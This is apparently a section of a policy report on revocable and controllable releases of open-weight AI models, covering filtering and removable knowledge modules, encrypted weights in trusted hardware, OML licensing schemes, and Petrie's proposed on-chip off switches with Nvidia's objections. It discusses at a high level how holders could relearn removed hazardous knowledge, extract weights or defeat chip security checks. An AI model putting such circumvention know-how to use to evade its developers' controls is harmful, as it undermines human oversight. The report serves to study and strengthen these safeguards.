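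"Sealing" is also a strong word for what happened inside the model. In the one model the team examined this way, the average slope at the chosen gates fell by about 24% on forbidden material and by 11% on material the model was supposed to keep learning from. The biology and hacking tests ran for 150 updates, while *Deep Ignorance* ran 10,000 with the same number of examples per update. So far the approach slows some kinds of relearning in some models, though it may well improve.

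### Removable modules

No one can get the sensitive knowledge from a filtered model, including the vaccine researchers who need it. Training a second model with the knowledge left in would solve that, but it would require another training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by a team from AE Studio and Anthropic, investigates how to get both models from one run.

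They added small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on general text, the shared weights learn as usual. When it trains on virology, the virology module always learns and the shared weights learn only some of the time. Each layer then computes

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + … + m₄ × module₄(x)

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 to keep a module or 0 to remove it. With four subjects there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations.

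The team's main measure was the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model that has had 60% of the training. In a small test on children's stories, the topics the team kept averaged 0.95, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. One removed topic scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. The removed topics didn't fall near zero because predicting one children's story takes mostly the same knowledge as predicting any other.

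A more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and a rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. Removing modules again worked about as well as filtering, and much better when only half the training text had labels. In that case, filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects because unlabeled virology papers stayed in the training data, while the modular models reached 0.60. This could matter in practice, since nobody can label web-scale data perfectly. Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing modules stayed close to filtering in performance and became more effective as the models grew.

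The retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject. *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery by anyone with substantially more data or computing power. They also haven't tested how well the modules survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

The title of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is accurate when a model runs on the developer's own servers. The operator can turn the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else, and can later reverse either decision. With an open-weight release, the developer would delete the module before publishing the file. Holders can't turn on a module they never received, but the developer's choice is final once the file is published. If the developer publishes the module too, holders control whether it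 is on.

A company could publish the core and keep the sensitive modules on its own servers, where it could still shut them off. But this works only for subjects that the developer identified before training and managed to separate from general knowledge. Anthropic warns that some capabilities may be too entangled for any method to separate, and it has not used the technique in any Claude model. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said modular training might be promising for their safety.

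### Accidental changes and deliberate ones

Holders who cooperate can still damage a safeguard by accident, because companies often train open-weight models further on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. This is probably the best argument for filtering for a developer worried about careless users. The retest by Rosati and colleagues doesn't bear on it, because they tested what happens when someone deliberately teaches a model the missing subject.

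A safeguard must also let honest holders adapt the model, or they will choose another one. Gradient sealing passed a first test of this, in which three protected models predicted new text almost exactly as well as unprotected ones after two rounds of harmless training.

At most, these methods have been shown to make an attack harder for a determined holder. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Each of their longest tests took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and someone able to train for 100 steps can almost certainly train for thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good training material. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and actually dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. But they didn't test how much of it an attacker would need. They also pointed out that experiments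 like these can show only that particular attacks failed, and that others might do better.

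## Encrypted weights and cryptographic licensing

Encryption can make a check-in compulsory. The developer publishes the weights in encrypted form, and a copy is unusable until the holder's machine obtains a key. The developer can attach conditions to the key and refuse it to anyone whose permission has ended. How well this works depends on where the decrypted weights are held while the model runs.

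### A locked file

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple version of cryptographic licensing that extends Safetensors, a popular file format for publishing weights. The software encrypts each of the several hundred tables of numbers in a weights file with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The file also carries signed conditions for its use. To load the model, the holder's computer sends those conditions and some information about itself to a key server, which returns the master key if the computer meets the conditions.

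The lock adds little overhead. It added 178 kilobytes to a model with 32 billion parameters. Loading the encrypted model took 95 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for the unencrypted model in one common setup and under 2 seconds in another. Most of the delay came from copying data in memory. The software decrypts each table only once, so encryption doesn't slow the model's answers.

Encryption stops someone who copies the file without a key from using the model. But once an approved holder loads the model, the readable weights sit in that computer's ordinary memory, where its owner can copy them. If the key server later denies a new key, any unencrypted copy the owner has already saved will still work.

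### Keeping the key inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data and code hidden even from the machine's owner. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list three properties of such an area. The hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the rest of the machine never has, detects tampering with that memory, and can sign a report stating which software it loaded there (remote attestation). A developer could use these properties to distribute a revocable model:

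1. The developer encrypts the weights, publishes the encrypted file and keeps the key.
2. The holder downloads the file and starts an approved inference program inside the protected area. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them. The private key never leaves the protected area.
3. The hardware computes a short code from the software it has loaded and signs a report containing that code and the public key. Anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer.
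4. The developer's server checks that the hardware is genuine, that the code matches an approved program, and that the developer hasn't revoked the model or this holder's permission. It then locks the weights key with the public key and sends it along with an expiry time.
5. The program unlocks the weights key, decrypts the weights and runs the model, all inside the protected area.
6. Before the expiry time, the program asks for a new authorization. If none arrives, it erases the key and the readable weights and stops.

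The encrypted file is still on the holder's disk afterward, but nobody can run it. The expiry works as a dead-man's switch, like the check-in software described earlier, except that a holder can't get around it by using another inference program. A different program would produce a different code in step 3, so the server would withhold the key in step 4.

The expiry needs a clock that the holder can't turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among the requirements for a related system of controls on chips.

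Most of these steps appear in published systems. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes nearly the same exchange, which lets outsiders test a secret model and ends by shutting down the protected area. *EigenAI* (2026) protects users' requests instead of weights, but its way of handling keys would also work for weights. It splits a key among several servers, each of which releases its share only to a protected area that passes attestation. If any three of five servers could supply the key, a hacker who took over one or two of them could neither release the key nor shut everybody down. But a legitimate shutdown would also need at least three operators to agree.

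*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces the idea of running a protected model on the user's own device to work done between 2018 and 2021, which kept the user's data on the device and hid the provider's weights from the user. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying the license to one device so that nobody can move the weights to another.

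### What the protection costs

Protected areas were once found only in ordinary processors. Nvidia added them to its AI chips in 2023 and has since extended them to systems of eight H100 or H200 chips working together. Three groups have measured how much running inside a protected area slows language models down. Chrapek and Copik tested H100 chips for *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Wang, Waqas and Smith tested H100s rented from Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, tested the newer B200.

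| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik, H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200, software as shipped | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report higher speed losses than the table does, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower speed, while the table's figures are relative to the unprotected speed. Users in their tests also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token of an answer.

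Asad and Grunseid traced much of the variation to software. An ordinary processor controls the AI chip by sending it many small commands, and in protected mode each command takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels through an encrypted channel. They imitated one step of text generation, which involved about 181 commands. In protected mode, the step took 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when the software bundled them. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that adding attestation to a protected machine did not slow inference.

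None of these tests used a model as large as Kimi K3. The eight B200 chips that Asad and Grunseid used together have about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, less than the 1,680 that vLLM estimates for K3. A larger model can run across two servers, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers and expect it to be harder to protect. Nvidia's protected mode for eight-chip H100 and H200 systems also leaves the links between chips unencrypted to keep them fast.

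### When the holder is the attacker

The performance studies don't test whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a standard security feature, turned off. Confidential computing is usually sold to customers who want protection from the company whose machines they rent. But revocation may have to keep out someone who owns the machine, has it in a private building and can work on it for months. Petrie and Aarne write that the security hardware already on AI chips is limited and does not completely resist physical attack.

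This matters more for revocation than for most uses of protected hardware. An attacker who breaks into one protected machine in a bank gets the secrets on that machine, but a single holder who extracts a model's weights can publish them, and everyone then has an ordinary open-weight model that the developer can't revoke. The protection would need to hold on every machine that ever receives a key, for as long as the model is worth stealing. The developer could reduce the risk by giving keys only to organizations it knows, but then the release would be much less open.

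### OML and its variants

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to define what a revocable release should do. The team came from the Sentient Foundation, Princeton and two other universities. The letters stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that anyone can download the model and run it locally, its owner can charge for use, and it works properly only for uses the owner has permitted.

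In this definition, a holder who wants to run the model on an input x first sends the owner h(x), a code that commits the holder to that input. If the owner approves, it uses its secret key to produce a permission p that is valid only for x. The released model takes both x and p. Its output must be very close to the original model's if the permission is valid, and must differ from it by more than a set amount otherwise. The scheme should also add little computation.

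The owner could revoke such a model almost immediately by issuing no more permissions. But users would have to contact the owner for permission to run each prompt, which fits badly with the paper's own description of open access, in which distributed models are "immutable artifacts independent of their creators."

Cheng and colleagues explain why an ordinary permission check won't do. If the program checks p and then runs the normal model, a holder who can see the whole program can remove the check. They want the check mixed so thoroughly into the calculation that removing it would ruin the model. They compare five ways to get some or all of the way there, and the ratings below are theirs:

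| Variant | How it controls use | Strength against a holder who can inspect everything | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Hides the check in scrambled code | Low | Negligible |
| Protected hardware | Checks permission before decrypting the weights | Strong | Moderate |
| Encrypted computation | Owner decrypts only permitted answers | Strong | Very high |
| Mixture ("Melange") | Gives critical parts strong protection and scrambles the rest | Partial | Depends on the size of the critical parts |
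| Fingerprints (OML 1.0) | Detects unpermitted use afterward | Partial | Low |

The hardware rating holds only if the chipmaker built the protection correctly. The paper also calls this variant impossible for models with billions of parameters because no suitable AI chips were on sale, which is no longer true.

Even a perfect lock would leak the model slowly through its answers, since a holder can train another model on them. Cheng and colleagues put a number on this. Suppose the original belongs to a family of models whose complexity is d. A holder can then learn to imitate it with an average squared error of at most ε, and a probability of success of at least 1 − δ, from

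N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

permitted answers, where C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. An owner who wants to prevent imitation has to ration answers below a limit of this form. The paper doesn't give a value of C that would let an owner calculate the limit for a real language model, and the formula counts only answers, not the computing needed to learn from them. But it does show that distillation, already a problem for hosted models, would remain one for locked copies.

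### Computing without readable weights

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, producing an encrypted result. In the OML version, the owner publishes encrypted weights, the holder runs the model on them, and the owner decrypts the output if the holder has a valid permission. Readable weights never exist on the holder's machine, so the security depends on mathematics rather than on a chip. However, the owner has to decrypt every answer before the holder can use it, and could read it in the process.

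The best recent measurements come from a related problem, in which a user encrypts a prompt to hide it from the server running the model. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their system, Themis, to run an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. One pass, which yields at most the first token of an answer, took 366 seconds on an H100, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method they adapted. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a model and prompt of the same size on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

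Without encryption, such a pass would take roughly 10 milliseconds on an H100. By that estimate, even the faster system is about ten thousand times slower on one chip, within the range of 1,000 to 100,000 that Cheng and colleagues gave.

Encrypting the weights would probably require even more computation. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes encrypting the weights and encrypting the prompts as two options that differ in speed. Fan and colleagues encrypted only prompts, so most of their multiplications combined an encrypted number with a readable weight. If the weights were encrypted, every intermediate result would be too, and nearly all the multiplications after the first step would combine two encrypted numbers. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies this operation as especially computationally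 demanding.

Indistinguishability obfuscation, a more ambitious approach, would turn a program into a form that anyone can run but that reveals very little about how it works. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody could tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cheng and colleagues prove that if this were available for AI models, and nobody could forge permissions, a release could satisfy both of their security requirements, which are that a holder can neither extract a working model nor fake a permission. The holder could also read the model's answers without the owner having to decrypt them.

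The technique is not close to ready for that. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, greatly improved the estimated efficiency of one major step, but the paper, last revised in June 2026, still calls the technique "far from practical." In Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, an interviewer who had spoken with Suegami's team wrote that a truly practical version was "still a long ways off." PSE's *Machina iO*, the team's roadmap at the Ethereum Foundation, set a 2026 goal of handling programs with at least 64 bits of input. By comparison, a 128-token prompt for Llama 3 is about 2,200 bits, and the program to obfuscate would be the entire model. The early software also omitted important parts of the design. It encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole program, according to Suegami (2025) in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*.

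### Tracing a copy without stopping it

In OML 1.0, the only variant that Cheng and colleagues built and tested, the owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, called fingerprints. The owner then releases the weights in readable form, so the model is not locked. Companies that want to host the model sign a license, put down a deposit and report each use. Inspectors later send some of the secret prompts to public services. If a service gives the secret response and there is no record of a permitted use, its operator loses the deposit.

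If an operator fails to report a fraction α of its traffic, the chance of catching it with n secret prompts is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If the operator hides 10%, 50 prompts give a 99.5% chance. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and at least half typically survived ordinary further training.

This could make commercial hosts pay what they owe, but it does little to enforce a shutdown. An inspector can't send prompts to a copy running in a private building, and someone who never signed the license has no deposit to lose. Even after detection, the service keeps running until its operator or a court stops it. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that watermarks, which are identifying patterns in a model's weights or behavior, may help detect theft but can't prevent use.

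A watermark can stop a model only if something else checks for it. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes devices whose protected hardware checks for the right watermark and blocks any model that lacks it. This lets a device maker keep unauthorized models off its own products, but it doesn't stop the watermarked model from running on a computer without the check.

### What a revocable release gives up

A developer can revoke a copy only while no holder has the weights in readable form. But people need readable weights to do most of the things they choose open-weight models for.

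Outside researchers use unencrypted weights to check a developer's claims. For example, Rosati and colleagues had to modify the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models to retest them. If the models had been locked, the researchers would have needed the developer to approve a program for that experiment. The developer might have agreed, but it would then have been choosing who could test its work and how.

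People who adapt models would face similar limits. They could train inside protected hardware, and many could tolerate a slowdown of 10% to 13%. But the developer would have to approve the training software, and the derivative would also have to stay locked, because it would contain nearly everything in the original. This would help in a shutdown, because the developer could revoke derivatives together with the original without having to find them first.

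A holder could work offline only until the current authorization expired. Holders would also have fewer choices of equipment. The tests of protected inference described above all used data-center chips, so they don't cover people who might want to run a model like Muse Glimmer on a Mac or a home graphics card. Independent projects such as vLLM and SGLang could still supply inference programs, but the developer would have to approve each version before the server released a key to it.

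Some benefits of local use would remain. The holder's data could stay in the building, and the developer couldn't quietly replace the model, as it can with a hosted service. That may be most of what a hospital or bank wants. Google already sells its closed Gemini models on this basis. In August, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that customers could run Gemini in their own data centers, with protected areas on both the ordinary processors and the AI chips. Nvidia describes the intended customers as public bodies, healthcare providers and financial firms with strict rules about where their data can go. According to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, the hardware also lets the model's owner protect it from unauthorized access and tampering.

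These customers never had readable Gemini weights, so the lock removes no access they had before. They are also identifiable organizations with contracts to lose, and few would attack their own machines to extract a model. Some sites have no outside network connection. A developer could stop a model there only by letting its authorization expire, and someone would have to carry in each renewal by hand. The customer would need a fallback in case a renewal came late.

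Controlled distribution therefore looks more promising as a way to extend hosting than as a way to replace open release. It would let a developer put a closed model on a customer's premises and still be able to stop it. A developer of open-weight models has less reason to adopt it, since users who want readable weights could switch to a rival that still published them.

Encryption cannot restrict weights that are already public, so Moonshot could lock only its future models. To affect existing copies, the control would have to be in the machine that runs them, such as a chip that needs regular authorization to run any workload. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might make this possible on existing hardware.

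## Off switches built into AI chips

A chip that needs regular permission to run would affect every model on it, including one released years earlier as an ordinary file. This is the main appeal of chip controls for people worried about open-weight models. The developer wouldn't have to lock the release, and the holder couldn't avoid the control by switching inference programs. But withholding permission would stop the machine from computing anything, not just from running the one model that a locked file would restrict.

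### Permission that runs out

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) concluded that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen or smuggled chip, because whoever has it can keep it in an unknown place, disconnected from the internet and behind shielding. He therefore proposed a dead-man's switch, which shuts the chip down when it stops receiving a signal, so cutting the connection triggers the shutdown.

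Petrie calls the small circuits that do the checking security blocks. Each one controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work and goes through the same steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authorizer.
2. The authorizer uses a secret key to sign a permission that is valid only for that number, and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
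4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to a counter, its usage allowance.
5. Each operation that the block controls takes one off the allowance.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The fresh random number prevents anyone from saving a permission and reusing it. If each of a million chips has 10,000 blocks, and each block needs two permissions a day for five years, the authorizer would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ permissions. A 128-bit number has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵, the same figure Petrie gives.

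The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so the chip doesn't need the trustworthy clock that expiring keys for encrypted weights require. But an authorizer that stopped signing would know only roughly how much more computing each chip could do, not when it would shut down. An allowance that covers one day at full speed lasts two days at half speed, and a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance indefinitely.

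The size of the allowance involves the same trade-off as the lifetime of a permission in check-in software. With two permissions a day, a busy chip stops within about 12 hours of the last one. Petrie suggests making permissions last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken connection. In an emergency, they could use a satellite link or carry the data on storage devices. Power cuts are harder to plan for because the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data center recovering from a blackout would need new permissions for every block before it could do any work.

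### Thousands of locks on one chip

Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie wants to reverse this by putting thousands of independent blocks on each chip, each with its own check. One block might do some of the chip's addition, and another might direct packets of data. If an attacker disabled the checks in some blocks, the others would still make the overall result wrong.

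Suppose an attack on a single block works 99.9% of the time, and the attacker has to defeat all 10,000. The chance of success on one chip is then

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. That may be roughly right for physical attacks on separate circuits, but not for a weakness that all the blocks share. If every block uses the same flawed circuit or signature method, someone who finds the flaw can defeat 10,000 blocks about as easily as one.

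The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

Other burdens are harder to estimate. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the chip down. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block needed two permissions a day, the authorizer would have to produce 20 billion signatures daily, or about 230,000 per second.

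Every renewal also sends data out of the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, which fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks than 10,000, since 10,000 numbers of 128 bits take up 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny, but some data centers stay disconnected from outside networks to protect secrets, and their operators might not want to regularly send out random-looking data that they can't interpret.

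### What the design is meant to withstand

Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of large numbers of chips (10,000 or more). His main assumed opponent is a secret project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, but no state backing. A more ambitious goal is to resist a government that has the chips and doesn't care whether its attempts to unlock them are discovered. Such a government might have helped make the chips, or might know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography.

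To protect legitimate owners, Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to stop permitted work, leak data from the chip or alter its calculations.

He goes through the main classes of attack and suggests a defense for each:

| Class of attack | Main defenses |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old permission | Tie each permission to a number that the block uses only once |
| Avoiding the parts of the chip that the blocks control | Audit the layout so that several blocks control every path |
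| Disturbing the electronics so that a check fails | Rely on thousands of separate checks, and randomize their timing |
| Physically altering the circuits | Place the security circuits right beside ones the chip needs |
| Extracting secrets from the chip | Store only a public key, which isn't secret |
| Tampering during design or manufacture | Audit the design, and take apart a sample of finished chips |
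| Breaking the cryptography | Use several unrelated methods on the same chip |
| Stealing or destroying the signing keys | Split control among several parties, and keep backups in different places |

The defenses are plausible, but Petrie reports no tests of them on a manufactured chip. Outsiders would need to examine the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys before they could trust the result. A fault in the blocks could also stop honest customers from using their chips, though Petrie thinks chipmakers could control this risk as they do for other components they buy.

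He leaves open who the authorizer should be and how it should decide. He mentions national regulators and groups of countries with an international agreement as candidates, but not model developers. If a shutdown law required Moonshot to stop Kimi K3, Moonshot could use this switch only if the authorizer agreed to act for it.

When several parties authorize the chips to run, the rule for whose signatures are required determines who can turn the chips off. If every party had to sign each permission, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. Control over an encrypted model depends on a similar rule when several servers share its key.

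### Proposals, prototypes and products

Petrie had earlier proposed putting the switch in firmware, the low-level software that a chip runs when it starts. This design, which remains a proposal, would use security hardware that chips already have, and he considered it the fastest way to get an off switch into use. A firmware update might also reach chips that customers have already bought, which new circuits cannot do, but somebody would have to install it on chips whose owners don't want it. The design's main weakness is that the check happens in one place, so a sophisticated physical attack would have a single target.

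The reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which include Petrie and Aarne's technical report, propose a broader mechanism. A separate processor would monitor what an AI chip does and enforce rules that the parties could update later. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip. This design would be more useful than a simple off switch for controlling particular models, because the processor could apply rules about the work the chip is doing, but it would have more parts to build and inspect.

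Two policy papers helped put such controls on the agenda. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), discusses on-chip mechanisms as a way to manage national-security risks from AI. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, considers technical features that might let chipmakers export chips that US rules would otherwise restrict. This approach would give chipmakers a commercial reason to add controls, since they could sell to more customers.

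Existing technology mostly reports on chips and doesn't stop them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia also introduced a finished product, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that customers can use it to locate their chips, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that they are genuine and unaltered. Companies can also buy protected hardware that withholds the key to an encrypted model, but it will still run other models.

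### What a chip switch would mean for released weights

Petrie's switch stops all computing on a chip rather than a particular model. If a government wanted to end the use of K3, the authorizer would have to refuse permission to every chip that might be running it. A university that used the same machines for K3 and climate simulations would lose both. In practice, the authorizer would need to know who was running K3 in order to cut off their chips, and the blocks wouldn't supply that information.

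Alternatively, the chip could identify its workload. Petrie lists as future work permissions that would allow computation only for specific weights or approved tasks. The blocks he describes couldn't do this alone, because a circuit that directs packets left or right has no information about which model they belong to. Another part of the system would have to identify the model and report it reliably.

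Even with reliable recognition, the authorizer would have to choose between listing forbidden models and listing approved ones. A list of forbidden models would miss any derivative that the authorizer hadn't found. A list of approved models would stop unknown derivatives automatically, but it would also keep a hospital from using a model it had just trained further on its own records, or a student from testing a new idea, until somebody approved the result. Training changes a model's weights at every step, so approval would have to cover the whole process and not just one file. Enforcing a shutdown order for K3 this way would therefore require a system of permits for AI computing.

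The switch would not affect chips already sold without it. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace continued and every new Nvidia chip had the switch from a certain date, chips without it would provide half of the total after ten months, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30. This decline would matter much more for training the largest models, which takes ever more computing, than for running a model that somebody has already downloaded. The number of old chips would fall only as they broke down, and eight GB300s would still be enough to run K3.

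Petrie's threat model fits training better for the same reason. The design is mainly meant to protect 10,000 chips, but someone who unlocked slightly fewer would have enough for 156 of the 64-accelerator systems that Moonshot recommends for K3. Unlocking even 64 chips would not necessarily be easy, since each would have thousands of blocks. But the design could meet its stated goal and still let someone unlock enough chips to run a released model for many users.

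A requirement in US law would also be unlikely to put an American off switch in chips from manufacturers such as Huawei. The main US chip-security bill leaves out the home graphics cards that can run small models.

A chip switch would therefore be most useful when someone is running a released model on stolen or smuggled hardware that was made with the switch. Authorities can't enforce an ordinary order against someone they haven't located, but that person's chips would eventually run out of allowance. For a known company in a friendly country, a legal order would probably achieve the same result with less disruption.

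### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. It argues that a permanent control the owner can't remove would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips that other people depend on. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down a system, and in Nvidia's view a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

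NVIDIA compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but a third party held the keys in escrow and the government could obtain them. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the company argues that the existence of government access was enough to damage users' trust.

The comparison is only partly fair to a design like Petrie's. Clipper gave the government a way to read private messages, while the security blocks are supposed to get no information about the owner's data and store no secret that a thief could use. They would also be public knowledge, so Nvidia's remark that there is no such thing as a good *secret* backdoor doesn't apply to them. But with both Clipper and the security blocks, every customer has to trust whoever holds a key somewhere else.

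The argument about single points of failure applies most strongly to that key. Petrie spreads the checks over thousands of circuits, but all of them depend on the authorizer. By his own account, an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and one who stole the keys could authorize unlimited use. Splitting control among several parties makes theft harder, and giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage from any one theft, but the chips still depend on the authorizer. With a dead-man's switch, a long outage at the authorizer could stop the chips even without an attack.

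How much harm this would cause depends on which chips have the switch. NVIDIA lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles among the products that use its processors. Petrie's proposal concerns AI accelerators, so it probably wouldn't affect most of these products. But hospitals and public services would be exposed, because they increasingly use AI that runs in data centers.

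Supporters of chip controls have argued with the industry mostly about location checks, which are less drastic than off switches. Trade associations wrote that the technology was untested and needed years of further review. The CAIS Action Fund replied that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop," and that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. It also objected to the demand that the technology first be proven at a global scale, since nobody can do that without deploying it. These are good answers to the claim that location checks can't work, but they don't address the objection to off switches, because a faulty off switch can stop a hospital's computers rather than just give a wrong location.

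Nvidia distinguishes hardware kill switches from software tools that customers use knowingly and by choice, which it supports. It compares a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia has since made one software tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. This doesn't contradict what it wrote about kill switches, because the tool's stated purpose is to monitor and verify chips.

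### Keys that nobody can replace

The worry about shared weaknesses became less theoretical on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in one company's software. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

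Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), one of the most common ways to sign data online. The statement does not identify ECDSA as one of the affected algorithms, so it does not show that the design is broken. But if a switch of this kind relied on an algorithm that later failed, anyone who could forge signatures could write their own permissions, and the authorizer could no longer turn the chips off.

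Internet companies can replace a weak algorithm by changing their software. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Owners of Petrie's chips could not do this, because both the public key and the circuit that checks signatures are fixed when the chip is made. He fixed the key deliberately, since a key written into the chip afterward would be easier to set wrongly, by accident or on purpose. So the algorithm has to stay secure for as long as anyone uses the chip, which Petrie assumes in his calculations is five years.

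He anticipated the problem and recommended putting several types of block on each chip. Some would use post-quantum signatures, and others would use AES-256, a standard encryption method in which the block and the authorizer share a secret. If 5,000 blocks used ECDSA and 5,000 used AES, someone who broke ECDSA would still face 5,000 working blocks. The drawback is that the AES blocks, unlike the ECDSA blocks, have to store secrets.

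A third type would use no cryptography. The manufacturer would store 10,000 secret bits in the block and give the authorizer a copy. Each month the block would select 50 of the bits, and a valid permission would have to contain them. After about 100 permissions, the authorizer would have revealed at most half of the secret. Petrie estimates that forging a permission for one block would then take about 2²⁵ guesses, or roughly a year if the block enforced a one-second wait between attempts. This is weak compared with ordinary cryptography, but no discovery in mathematics could break it.

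After the December announcement, a designer starting today would presumably rely more on post-quantum signatures, which would make the switch more expensive. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards, each signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA. One renewal for 10,000 blocks would need about 24 megabytes of signatures instead of 0.64. The 0.5% overhead also assumes a very compact ECDSA circuit. If a post-quantum block needed ten times as many transistors, the overhead would be 5%, enough to matter to a chipmaker.

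### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The main US bill on this subject grew out of concern about smuggling. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he initially planned to have regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up without a proper export license. The second set of rules would have created something close to an off switch, though its purpose was to prevent smuggling rather than to stop a dangerous model.

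Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. The bill would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches. The draft prohibited features that could disable a chip's functions without due process, deferred the question of slowing chips to a later feasibility study, and excluded consumer hardware.

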